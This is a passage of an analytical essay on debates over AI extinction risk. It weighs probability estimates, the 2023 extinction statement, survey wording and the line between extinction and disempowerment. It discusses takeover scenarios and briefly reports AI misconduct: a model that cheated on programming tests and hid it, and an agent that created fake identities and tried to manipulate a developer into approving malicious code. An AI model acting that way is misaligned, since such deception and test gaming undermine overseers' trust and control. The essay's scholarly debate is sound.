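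Kraus also finds the world around Sable hard to believe. Sable is good enough at mathematics to solve the Riemann hypothesis, yet its makers do no serious safety testing and no meaningful AI regulation exists anywhere. He considers the difficulty of alignment, the chances of a takeover and the events leading up to one to be open questions. He concludes that near certainty is premature, but that even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high.

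Most of these reviewers therefore accept something like the serious-risk claim. Barnett and colleagues grant only that AI poses specific risks in certain contexts, and they expect the most plausible ones to resemble problems that existing systems already have.

### How one reviewer reached 2.6 percent

Bentham's Bulldog put numbers on his disagreement. He listed five things that could prevent a catastrophe, and estimated the chance of each on the assumption that the earlier ones had failed:

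- People never build superintelligent agents (10 percent).
- Ordinary training turns out to be enough to keep them from becoming dangerously misaligned (70 percent).
- Researchers find better alignment methods that work (70 percent).
- An AI does something alarming before it is strong enough to win, and people shut it down (60 percent).
- The AI tries to kill or disempower everyone and can't (20 percent).

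A catastrophe requires all five to fail, so he multiplied the chances of failure:

0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 0.026, or 2.6 percent

The 2.6 percent figure covers permanent disempowerment as well as death, but excludes misuse. He put the chance that people will use AI to cause a comparable disaster at about 8 percent. He still considered 2.6 percent an insane level of risk, said readers were much more likely to die from misaligned superintelligence than in a car accident, and urged them to consider jobs in AI alignment.

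The 2.6 percent figure is not directly comparable to the book's thesis, because the thesis assumes that somebody has built superintelligence. On the narrow reading, it also assumes that they did so without better alignment methods. His own numbers differ considerably depending on how much is assumed.

| What is taken for granted | Calculation | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 | 2.6% |
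| Somebody builds superintelligence | 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 | 2.9% |
| The same, and nobody shuts it down after a near miss | 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.8 | 7.2% |
| The same, and no better alignment methods arrive | 0.3 × 0.8 | 24% |

(The last two rows assume that his other estimates stay the same when a stage is removed.) So a reader who cites 2.6 percent against the narrow thesis exaggerates the disagreement about ninefold. The disagreement is still large, since 24 percent is far from certainty.

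Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, discussed the list with Bentham's Bulldog and published a long reply. He objected that the calculation commits what Yudkowsky calls the "multiple-stage fallacy", which is making an event look improbable by splitting it into enough steps and giving each a moderate-sounding probability. Harms used the same method to make survival look unlikely in an invented example. If humanity has a 99 percent chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, its chance of being wiped out at some point is 63 percent.

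People who reason this way also tend to ignore other routes to the same outcome and to learn too little from each failure. The second error can make a big difference. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy, in which case any given attempt works 95 percent of the time, or hard, in which case it works 45 percent of the time. A first attempt then has a 70 percent chance of working. But if it fails, alignment is probably hard, and a second attempt has only about a 49 percent chance. Replacing the second 70 percent with 49 percent raises the total from 2.6 to 4.4 percent. Harms suspected that Bentham's Bulldog made this kind of mistake, because he gave reinforcement learning as a reason for hope in the third stage after assuming in the second that it wasn't enough.

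Bentham's Bulldog had anticipated the objection. He said his estimates already accounted for the earlier failures, and that people also make the opposite error of forgetting to multiply the probabilities of the many things a story needs. The objection is a good reason to think his figure is too low, but not to adopt a view close to the authors'. If a catastrophe needs five things to go wrong, each has to be about 99 percent likely for the catastrophe to be 95 percent likely.

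### Asserting a claim and asking readers to be sure of it

Harms also argued that critics who call the book overconfident have misunderstood its purpose. He says its thesis is that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence with modern methods, not that readers should believe this with more than 90 percent probability. The authors are very pessimistic, and so is Harms, but he says their pessimism comes from years of looking for solutions and failing to find any. He describes the book as a deliberately short introduction. He thinks a lay reader who finishes it as pessimistic as the authors has made an error, because no single book on a controversial subject should make anyone that confident.

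The distinction is real. A historian may argue in a short book that a king was murdered without expecting readers to be as sure of it as she is after twenty years in the archives. But a reviewer can still ask how well the book's reasons support that conclusion. If they leave the question open, the reviewer can fairly say so, and replying that the book is about the king, not about anyone's confidence, doesn't answer the criticism. Harms comes close to agreeing with the reviewers. If a careful reader should finish *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* well short of near certainty, then its arguments do not establish its thesis with near certainty.

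His account is also hard to reconcile with what Yudkowsky and Soares have written. In *Resources for Introduction*, they explain that they meant the book "to stand on its own and to cover the entire core argument". But some of what persuaded them is in their online material rather than the book. That material describes workshops where mathematicians tried to design an AI that would let people correct its goals, and came up with no really good idea. *The title is reasonable* defends the book but argues that leaving this episode out was a mistake, because readers will wonder why the two men are so confident.

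Harms says that the authors argue for three separate things:

1. If anyone builds superintelligence with modern methods, everyone dies.
2. It is plausible that humanity will build it with something like those methods.
3. We should take dramatic action to stop until better methods exist.

Yudkowsky and Soares describe the first claim as an easy call, but they do not say the same about when superintelligence will arrive. The review in Reason combines the first two claims, reporting that they think research will inevitably produce superintelligence, which will inevitably kill everyone. Someone who argues for each of the three claims separately is not using one to get another accepted without argument. Critics can also reject one claim and accept the others, as Bentham's Bulldog does when he puts the chance of building superintelligence at 90 percent but disputes what would follow.

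Harms does not always keep the three claims separate. When he lists routes to disaster that Bentham's Bulldog left out of his stages, he includes misuse, and says that the title would still be true if people used a superintelligence to build a bioweapon that killed everyone. In a footnote he imagines a reader calling this a motte-and-bailey and agrees that it is "motte-and-bailey adjacent". He defends it by saying that the danger of misuse is also a reason for a halt. That supports the third claim, but not the argument that AI will have goals of its own and act on them against us, which most of the book defends.

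In the comments under his reply, someone asked why the book had that title if the point was not to convince people of it. He answered that his sense was that the book was meant to get people to take the risk seriously, as Bentham's Bulldog does. He didn't really think it was meant to convince readers that its title was clearly true.

On its own, this looks very much like a retreat, because the commenter challenged the near-certainty claim and Harms defended the serious-risk claim instead. But Harms did not write the book and was guessing at other people's intentions, so an accusation against Yudkowsky and Soares has to rest on what they have said themselves. Harms also acknowledged the stronger view in the same reply, saying that he shared their pessimism and that anyone who puts the chance of doom, if somebody builds superintelligence, below 5 percent is overconfident or uninformed.

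### Whether the authors have retreated

In his interview with Clearer Thinking, Soares rejected a weaker version of his argument. The host, Spencer Greenberg, summarized it as the claim that powerful AI without good values might do things that greatly harm us, such as killing us. Soares agreed that this was the gist but objected to "might". If AI doesn't care about us and uses the world's resources for its own ends, he said, "we tend to die as a side effect". Greenberg later asked which misunderstandings he encountered most often. Soares said that people mishear him as warning of a tiny risk that deserves a lot of attention. He pointed out that the book is not called "If Anyone Builds it, There's a Tiny Chance We All Die", and said that he and Yudkowsky had chosen the title to prevent this misunderstanding.

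This is hard to reconcile with Harms's guess about the title, though a person can want readers both to take a risk seriously and to know that it isn't small.

One answer in the interview comes closer to a retreat. Greenberg passed on a listener's question about why anybody should take "hand-wavy theoretical arguments" about AI seriously when climate scientists have data and models. Soares first defended the strong claim, with the story of the village dictator and the example of a model that cheated on programming tests and then hid it better when a user complained. He then said that the burden of proof should fall on those who say everything will obviously be fine, not on those who think automated intelligence would change things. A critic could fairly object that almost everyone agrees smarter machines would change things, and that someone can doubt they will kill everyone without thinking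 all will be well. Still, the answer isn't a full retreat, because Soares had already given reasons for the strong claim and the listener had asked only why the subject deserved attention.

The book's online supplement softens the title slightly. Under the heading *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, it says the title "isn't intended to communicate complete certitude" and compares it to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison. The friend might get to hospital and survive, paralyzed, thanks to an unprecedented cure. But the answer opens by saying that it is "overwhelmingly more likely that AI kills everyone", so the claim changes only from certain death to very probable death. Yudkowsky's own estimates are similar. Kraus reports that Yudkowsky once told a New York Times columnist that the columnist had a 99.5 percent chance of dying at the hands of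 AI. Harms guesses that Yudkowsky is about 99 percent sure of catastrophe if somebody builds a strong superintelligence without a breakthrough in alignment, though he says Yudkowsky doesn't like to give such figures.

Other researchers would have preferred a claim that is easier to defend. Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, commented under Raemon's post that the authors seemed to be defending a probability above 98 percent. He thought 20 percent was highly defensible and enough to justify many of their conclusions. Raemon copied into the thread Soares's response to this sort of criticism. Soares found it weird that people in AI call him "overconfident" when they could be saying that the world should stop, and that "I have more hope than he does, but it's far too dangerous". This changes the subject from whether his confidence is justified to what people should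 do if it isn't. But Soares acknowledged the disagreement about probability and did not pretend to have asserted only the lower figure.

Soares conceded more about the word "dies". Greenblatt had objected that a victorious AI might keep some people alive, because doing so would take very few of its resources. Soares replied that he found this less likely than Greenblatt did, and that he was willing to count more outcomes as death. He would include a world in which AI turned humans into something as different from us as dogs are from wolves, and one in which it sold digital backups of humanity to aliens. He defended saying "everyone dies" to a general audience, arguing that a title has to be short and that most people would regard the more likely of these outcomes as death.

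Greenblatt also counted the strange cases as death. He objected because he expected at least some humans to remain alive in the ordinary sense in most worlds where AI takes over. He thought a takeover would probably kill most people, but put the chance that it would kill literally everyone at perhaps 30 percent. On his figures, the title describes a minority of the catastrophes its authors warn about. Soares did not fall back on the possibility claim, and he gave his reasons publicly. But a reader who sees only the cover will take "everyone dies" to mean that every human being is dead, which is narrower than the claim Soares was defending.

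## The 2023 extinction statement and the Montreal researchers' objection

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. The sentence calls for making it "a global priority" to reduce "the risk of extinction from AI", alongside other dangers to whole societies, such as nuclear war and pandemics. The center needed wording that hundreds of people would sign, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares had to agree only with each other when they chose their title two years later.

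More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed the statement, according to the New York Times report *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023). They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who won a Turing Award for their work on neural networks, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The climate campaigner Bill McKibben and the climate scientist Alan Robock also signed. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, told Roose that he kept the text to 22 words so that experts who disagreed about specific risks and remedies could all support it.

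The sentence gives no probability, cause or date. It comes closest to the serious-risk claim, because a negligible risk could hardly be a global priority. But two days after the launch, one signatory, the security expert Bruce Schneier, wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he did not think AI could wipe out humanity. He had thought he was grouping AI with pandemics and nuclear weapons, and he called spending as much effort on it as on future pandemics "a really low bar". The headlines about extinction surprised him, and he decided he should learn not to sign group statements. His misreading is weak evidence about the other signatories, but it is a reason not to treat every signature as a forecast.

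In July 2023, the magazine Noema published *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an objection by Blake Richards, Dhanya Sridhar and Guillaume Lajoie of Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, and Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google. They argued that one species wipes out another by competing for resources, hunting it or changing its environment, and that AI could do none of these on its own because people supply its electricity and chips. In their view, a superintelligence could dispense with people only after mining, shipping, chipmaking and power generation had become fully automatic, and people could intervene at each step towards that. They called extinction by a rogue AI "extremely unlikely", though "not an impossibility". They wanted some research on it to continue but did not want the risk to become a global priority.

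That September, Olivier Coutu, who thought the AI safety community could learn from such critics, interviewed the three Montreal researchers. The term motte-and-bailey appears in his account, *Disagreements over the prioritization of existential risk from AI* (2023).

### From a rogue AI to people using AI

The three told Coutu that they preferred the phrase "rogue AI takeover" to "x-risks from AI" because they were wary of people changing what was being argued. Sridhar had seen people use motte-and-bailey tactics over which agent is "the seed of chaos", first introducing an AI with goals of its own and then replacing it with a human organization using a powerful AI.

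Here the bailey is the danger from a rogue AI, and the motte is the danger from people misusing AI. These critics can hardly dispute the motte, since they accept in their own essay that misuse of AI could cause massive death.

The 2023 statement makes it easy to switch between claims, because "extinction from AI" could describe a machine that turns on its makers or a cult that uses a chatbot to design a plague. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, objected to this on the day the statement was released. They thought "risks from AI" was ambiguous but implied an autonomous rogue agent. They also thought a "rogue human" with AI's help was far more likely to do the same damage, and to do it sooner.

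More recently, Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, asked for the same precision with a formula from risk analysis:

risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

Hazard is the probability of the harmful event, exposure is the value of what the event threatens, and vulnerability is how badly the event would damage what is threatened. A speaker who switches from discussing a rogue AI to discussing a terrorist has changed the hazard and probably the vulnerability too, so a risk estimate for one scenario can't be reused for the other.

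Defenders reply that misuse and loss of control are separate risks, and that they argue for each separately. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) supports them to some extent. In it, Hendrycks lists malicious use among the immediate risks, then adds the risk that future AIs could threaten human existence. Bentham's Bulldog likewise gave separate figures of 2.6 percent for misalignment and about 8 percent for misuse. Michael Nielsen's *ASI existential risk* (2025) goes further by making misuse part of its main claim. Nielsen argues that the fundamental danger is the raw power superintelligence would confer, whether or not it escapes control, and that many people wrongly dismiss existential risk because they find a rogue AI implausible.

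This clears people who make both arguments from the start, but not someone who is asked about a rogue AI and talks only about terrorists. Sridhar says she has met such people, and there is no particular reason to doubt her. But she names nobody, and Coutu's account includes no exchange that readers could check, so her complaint doesn't show that any particular advocate has done this.

### From extinction to other harms

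Lajoie described something slightly different and did not call it a motte-and-bailey. He said that when he explains why extinction doesn't worry him much, the other person typically brings up risks that are very bad but not existential, and will "effectively imply that I am denying those risks". He does not deny any of them, and the essay he co-wrote discusses mass surveillance, disinformation and biased automated decisions at length.

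The other person in Lajoie's story makes two mistakes at once. They retreat from the claim about extinction to a claim about grave harm, and they set up a straw man by attributing to Lajoie a denial he never made. The straw man makes the retreat harder to notice. Lajoie has to spend his next turn explaining that he does care about surveillance, and the conversation may never get back to extinction.

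Someone who raises a permanent loss of human control has a defence if the subject was existential risk and not extinction specifically, because "existential risk" covers that outcome too. Biased mortgage decisions are not existential in either sense. Benthall finds the same vagueness in Samuel Marks's phrase "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)" and asks which outcomes are similarly bad. Permanent disempowerment is one possible answer, but readers shouldn't have to guess which outcome the writer meant.

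Coutu accepted the criticism. He suggested that people worried about AI define their terms and scenarios more rigorously at the start of such conversations, so that neither side can shift between them.

### From worth studying to a global priority

Richards thought it was great that some people work on extinction risk, hold conferences about it and fund that work. He objected to treating it like global warming, where every government contributes massive funds and the problem shapes regulation. He said politicians remember only a few points from any meeting, and extinction would certainly be one of them, replacing something like a warning against using biased models in mortgage calculations. He told Coutu he would have supported a milder sentence that called extinction "something that researchers need to consider".

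Richards's sentence depends on little more than the possibility claim. The published one also depends on a probability that isn't tiny, a comparison with other problems, and some reason to think that more attention would help. The signatories offered their authority but no arguments for any of this. The press release still said they were "establishing" the risk as one of the world's most important problems. Signatures can establish that experts are worried, but not how the risk ranks against other problems.

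Still, nobody concealed the stronger claim, because the statement includes the words "global priority". Hendrycks told Fox News, in *Next generation arms race could cause 'extinction' event*, that he hoped the world would address AI as it does other global priorities, through measures "like international agreements or regulation". On Chappell's first test, he would presumably not have been satisfied with Richards's version. But he did not retreat to it either, since in his published remarks from the launch he defended "global priority" and not just "worth considering".

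The Noema essay argued against making extinction a priority by comparing the case for it to Pascal's wager, in which hell is so bad that any chance of it, however small, outweighs everything else. If the harm from extinction is infinite, multiplying it by any probability above zero still gives infinity, so extinction always takes priority.

However, the case for priority doesn't need infinities. Counting only the eight billion people alive today, a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction amounts to 8 million expected deaths, and a one-in-a-billion chance amounts to eight. "Extremely unlikely" could describe either, but only the first would justify a large effort. *A response to the Richards et al*, written by an undergraduate, recognizes that the whole dispute depends on how unlikely extinction is. It argues that unless extinction is very improbable, calling it a distraction is like objecting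 to long-term climate policy because there will be a heatwave tomorrow.

Richards distrusts such numbers. He told Coutu to imagine a paleontologist who has almost no evidence about the color of an extinct dinosaur. She could poll her colleagues and report a probability for each color, but it would be more honest to say she doesn't know. This is a fair warning about surveys, but it also applies to the phrase "extremely unlikely", which is a probability estimate too, even though it gives no number.

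The essay also asks why people who find the risk plausible don't want to stop all AI research or bomb data centers. It suggests that most researchers would reject such measures because they don't really believe in the danger. But someone can think a risk is serious and still oppose a particular remedy. *Munk AI debate*, a commentary on a public debate about AI risk, gives the example of alcoholism, which its writer considers a big problem without wanting Prohibition back. The writer also considers existential risk from AI a very big problem, but was weakly against a proposed ban on large training runs.

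### AI now and climate science in the 1970s

Coutu asked the three whether they would also tell people to focus on the current harms of climate change instead of cutting emissions. They said the cases differ because scientists understand emissions much better and know that they are virtually certain to cause substantial harm. Sridhar said the remedy is also clear, whereas experts disagree about whether even a pause in AI development would make people safer.

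Richards thought AI researchers were in the position of climate scientists in the 1970s, before the data was clear. If the evidence on AI became as clear as the climate evidence was around 2000, he would make AI safety a priority. He granted that limiting emissions earlier would have made today's transition easier. But limiting industry too early would have lost much of its benefit, and he thought the same was true of AI.

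The comparison with climate change overstates how well AI risk can be measured. Charles Keeling began measuring carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa in 1958, and in 1979 a panel of American scientists estimated that doubling the amount in the air would warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5 degrees Celsius. Nobody can calculate the probability of losing control of AI from measurements of today's systems. A sceptic could reasonably say that the study of AI risk has not yet reached the stage climate science had reached in the 1970s.

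But the comparison is a poor reason to wait. Governments in the 1970s could have paid for research and efficiency without halting industry, and by the time the evidence would have satisfied Richards, the world had built far more that runs on fossil fuels. Richards's co-author Agüera y Arcas writes in *Evolutionary Transition*, a chapter of his 2025 book *What Is Intelligence?*, published by Antikythera, that decades of failure on emissions show how hard collective action is "even when we know exactly what we need to do".

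AI may also allow less time than climate change did. Climate scientists had more than twenty years between the 1970s and the millennium, and the evidence about AI has already changed a good deal since 2023. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites that year's International AI Safety Report, which found that current systems can't cause humanity to lose control. Axios explains that they would first have to become much better at long-term planning, evading oversight and resisting shutdown. But a month earlier, Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) described an Anthropic agent that created fake identities during an unusually permissive security test and tried to manipulate a real developer into approving malicious code, though no known harm resulted.

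The Noema essay considered whether an AI might manipulate people into doing physical work for it. It argued that society should deal with such manipulation as it deals with phishing, which today usually has a human scammer behind it. In this test the AI did the manipulating, which makes that response more urgent but also makes the rogue AI less hypothetical than it was when the essay was written. The essay's larger checkpoint is still some way off, since people still run the mines, factories and power plants that AI depends on.

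### What the authors and organizers have said since

Richards said what would change his mind, so his 2023 answers are a poor guide to what he would say about the evidence now. In the Noema essay, Agüera y Arcas and his colleagues compared AI extinction to an asteroid strike, a low-probability event that governments sensibly don't prioritize. In his 2025 book, Agüera y Arcas calls AI doom "more sensible" to worry about than an asteroid, given how fast AI is developing, but "nowhere near our known nuclear and climate risks".

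In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) call the idea of a single godlike machine mind "almost certainly wrong". They expect intelligence to grow through societies of people and AI agents, and they warn against policies aimed at "a technology that may never exist". Their argument works better against one story of takeover than against loss of control, which billions of interacting agents might also cause. They recognize some of that danger and ask for institutions in which AI systems check one another. In August 2026, Agüera y Arcas wrote that democracies, economies and legal systems "weren't built to absorb AI at the rate it's advancing".

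Other researchers in Montreal disagree with him about priorities. Bengio signed the 2023 statement. In *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026), David Krueger, who also works at Mila, makes a stronger demand than the signatories did.

The Center for AI Safety still hosts the 2023 sentence, now titled *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*. Hendrycks has meanwhile added a different cause of extinction. *Suicidal Compassion* (Hendrycks, 2026) warns that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a cosmos filled with blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to achieve it. This danger starts with people in an organization that has powerful AI, as did the one Sridhar's opponents ended up describing when she pressed them. But Hendrycks discusses it in a separate article. He would be retreating only if he offered it in reply to someone who doubted that an AI could go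 rogue.

Dario Amodei, who signed the statement, has come to share part of the critics' complaint. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he writes that some of the least sensible voices became the most prominent in 2023 and 2024, and called for extreme actions without the evidence to justify them. He blames sensationalistic social media accounts in particular, and says a backlash was inevitable.

Some recent warnings are more specific than the 2023 sentence. According to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano warned in September 2026 of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" and added that most people could die. He gave a cause, a rough date and an outcome short of extinction, so critics have specific claims to dispute.

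Christiano could be precise more easily because he was speaking for himself, but a joint statement that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reprinted in 2026 is also fairly precise. Its signatories, who include chief scientists and co-founders of competing AI companies, say they are worried about the automation of AI research. They ask the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" it. Hendrycks was probably right that fewer people would have signed a long list of remedies in 2023. The later statement suggests that he could have named one cause, though perhaps not with 350 signatories.

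## Survey figures that count extinction and disempowerment together

The one-sentence statement of May 2023 gave no probability. Advocates who want one can turn to a survey that AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran that October. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports answers from 2,778 researchers who had recently published at any of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. AI Impacts invited about 20,000 people, and 15 percent of those it reached took part.

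### The four questions

Almost every respondent answered two questions that mentioned extinction. One asked them to assume that machines will someday do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100 percent among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The other question had three versions, and each respondent saw one at random. All three asked for the probability of something causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", but each named a different cause, and one had a deadline.

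| Cause | Outcome | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "future AI advances" | Extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | Extinction or disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| "future AI advances", "within the next 100 years" | Extinction or disempowerment | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
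| Machines that outperform workers at every task | "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

None of the four survey questions is about extinction alone. Three also include disempowerment, and the fourth mentions extinction only as an example. A researcher who answered 5 percent may have thought the chance of extinction was 5 percent, or may have thought it was almost zero and the chance of a permanent loss of control was nearly 5 percent.

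The answers are also not very consistent. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could ruin humanity, so it can't be more likely than all the ways together, yet its median is twice as high. The "extremely bad" category seems to cover at least as much as the other questions do, yet it has the lowest mean. Grace and colleagues warn that wording affects such estimates. They cite another study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed almost a millionfold, depending on how the researchers asked. The difference between 5 and 10 percent here therefore deserves little weight.

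Katja Grace, who leads the survey, explained the combined wording in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025. Her team was interested in scenarios that are "effectively the end of humanity", not only those in which literally everyone is dead. She acknowledges that the wording leaves unclear how much of the probability belongs to extinction. She writes that there is some evidence the share is low, because some respondents mentioned other outcomes in their comments. She also says shortening the result to "risk of extinction" can mislead people.

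Her own team shortened it, though. The paper presents these results under the heading "How likely is AI to cause human extinction?", and the survey's web page at AI Impacts refers to "the extinction risk question". Someone who skims either one could repeat the error in good faith.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* is more careful and gives both parts of the wording, extinction and disempowerment. It also reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, declined to take part because he thought many of the questions assumed an "AI-doomer" perspective. AI Impacts replies that the invitation did not mention risk, and that respondents who had hardly thought about the subject also gave a median of 5 percent. This is a good answer to the suspicion that only worried people responded, but a weaker one to Dietterich's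 concern that the questions themselves suggested the idea of extinction to respondents.

### Narrower and newer surveys

A 2022 study asked forecasters about extinction alone. According to the journal version of the AI Impacts paper (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), the median estimate of the chance that AI would make humanity extinct by 2100 was 3 percent among AI experts and 0.38 percent among superforecasters, who have unusually good records at predicting events. The group of AI experts was small, and the uncertainty around their median ran from about 0.5 to 10 percent, so the gap between their 3 percent and the larger survey's 5 percent does not measure how much disempowerment adds.

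In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 35 percent of respondents said that slower AI progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. The two surveys may have worded the question differently, but it would be risky to assume that the 2023 answers reflect what researchers think today. AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024, and in October 2025 Grace described the results as "coming soon".

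Other recent surveys don't isolate extinction either. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked an audience at Harvard a slightly altered version of the combined question. The median answer before the event was in the 40 to 60 percent band, but the respondents had chosen to attend an event about existential risk.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers a survey from May and June 2026 that used a different threshold. The survey asked about a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, in which more than 10 percent of the people alive die within five years. The median expert put the chance of this by 2100 at 2 percent if AI progress by 2030 is slow and 10 percent if it is rapid. Such a catastrophe could leave almost nine in ten people alive, so the second figure is not another 10 percent chance of extinction, though a careless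 reader could easily take it for one. The question also excludes a permanent loss of control in which nobody dies.

### How 10 percent came to mean extinction

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, proposes a global halt. It appears in the 2026 proceedings of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. They write in the introduction that many experts see "around a 10% chance" of "future AI advances causing human extinction". The second phrase matches the AI Impacts survey question word for word, but omits the words that come next, "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

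They cite three sources for the claim:

- The AI Impacts survey. It supports the number reasonably well, since 10 percent was the median for one version and between 41 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least that much to the combined outcome. It does not support the word "extinction".
- Wikipedia's page on P(doom), which lists estimates by well-known people. Wikipedia defines the term as the probability of "existentially catastrophic outcomes", which is wider than extinction. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes this definition in a footnote, while its main text presents the same list as estimates of the risk of human extinction.
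- A page of quotations from leaders, compiled by the campaign group ControlAI. Such a page can show that particular people fear extinction, where that is the word they used. It can't show how many experts put the chance near 10 percent.

Two pages later, Scher and colleagues quote the survey accurately. They write that 38 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to an "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" outcome, on the condition that AI can outperform humans at every task. They also cite Amodei's estimate of a 10 to 25 percent chance that something goes catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization", which is also not quite extinction. Yet they open the next section by calling a 10 percent chance of extinction unacceptable. In the conclusion, they instead call a 10 percent chance of "catastrophic outcomes" unacceptable.

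Scher and colleagues argue that permanent disempowerment "would plausibly lead to human extinction", because the AIs might kill people to stop them from building rivals, or as a side effect of pursuing other goals. If disempowerment always ended in extinction, the combined figure and the extinction figure would eventually be the same, but they claim only that this is plausible. If Greenblatt is right that only about 30 percent of takeovers would kill everyone, a 10 percent chance of takeover means about a 3 percent chance of extinction. Scher and colleagues can use their argument to defend their own estimate, but not to tell readers what many experts think.

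This is a small case of "Motte, therefore Bailey", with the combined outcome as the motte and extinction as the bailey. The authors aren't retreating to the motte, because they print the accurate version themselves and nobody in the paper challenges them. They would presumably propose the same halt if the sentence read "extinction or permanent disempowerment", so the error gains them little except a more alarming introduction.

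*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of the field, contains a similar slip. It reports that AI researchers estimated a mean "14.4% extinction risk within 100 years", but that figure also covers disempowerment. A minority of very high answers also pulled the mean up to almost three times the median. The review then notes that people define "doom" in different ways.

Journalists also conflate extinction with broader outcomes. When an Anthropic researcher's resignation caused a public panic in September 2026, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that millions of people had discovered that AI researchers calculate the risk of human extinction. Its next sentence gave odds of 10 percent, 20 percent or sometimes far higher, but these were the odds of "AI catastrophe". Semafor reported Christiano's remarks about an irreversible loss of control under a headline about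 AI pioneers reaffirming a "human extinction warning".

Some researchers do mean extinction specifically. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) reported the view of Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic. According to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also put the chance of extinction at 10 percent or more, and called that "ridiculously high". An advocate who wants a 10 percent figure for extinction can cite both, but they show only that some prominent researchers hold this view, which is much weaker support than a survey of thousands would provide.

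### Nesov's case for keeping the terms apart

Vladimir Nesov, a regular contributor to LessWrong, describes a retreat that uses the same ambiguity in *Levels of Doom*. Someone who is worried about extinction may present their arguments as being about existential risk, which also covers permanent disempowerment. The wider claim is easier to support, because it comes true even if AI takes over and spares everyone. Nesov calls extinction the bailey here and existential risk the motte. (He has a second example, about people who welcome replacement by AI.)

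Nesov objects that the audience may not see disempowerment as bad, even if the speaker does and therefore feels that nothing has changed. Many people feel disempowered today and are doing fine, so they may not see a future run by AI as doom. Others expect humans to lose control even if everything goes well. These listeners can accept the motte without much minding it, and without being persuaded of anything about being killed. Nesov therefore wants to keep "AI notkilleveryoneism", a joking name for the effort to stop AI from killing everyone, about extinction.

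He also thinks that conflating the outcomes makes it hard to tell whether people disagree. Suppose one person says doom is 80 percent likely and another says 5 percent. If the first counts every future in which AI has the final say, and the second only those in which everyone dies, they might hold the same views.

Nesov hopes for a future in which people who want to can grow into beings as capable as the AIs, with no permanent limit on how much they matter, so he is not saying that disempowerment is acceptable. He believes that even if AIs cared about humanity just enough to preserve it in some form, many of Yudkowsky's arguments for expecting extinction would still suggest that disempowerment or something worse is nearly inevitable on the present course. An objection that works only against extinction therefore tends not to address the concerns of anyone who considers disempowerment similarly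 serious.

Greenblatt's point that a victorious AI could keep some people alive with very few of its resources counts against "everyone dies", but not against the claim that humans lose control for good. If engineers learned to give AI the goals they intend, that would count against both claims. A critic who has made only Greenblatt's argument still has to answer most of Yudkowsky's case. But an advocate who warns of disempowerment instead of extinction has to explain why it would be so bad, which hardly anyone needs explained about extinction.

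### If both outcomes are terrible

Someone might object that distinguishing extinction from disempowerment is pedantic, since both would be terrible. Grace partly agrees, and writes in the AI Impacts FAQ that the distinction isn't important for many purposes. The survey's wording gives her some support, because "similarly permanent and severe" suggests counting only disempowerment that is about as bad as extinction. A respondent who imagined humans living as contented pets could therefore have left that outcome out.

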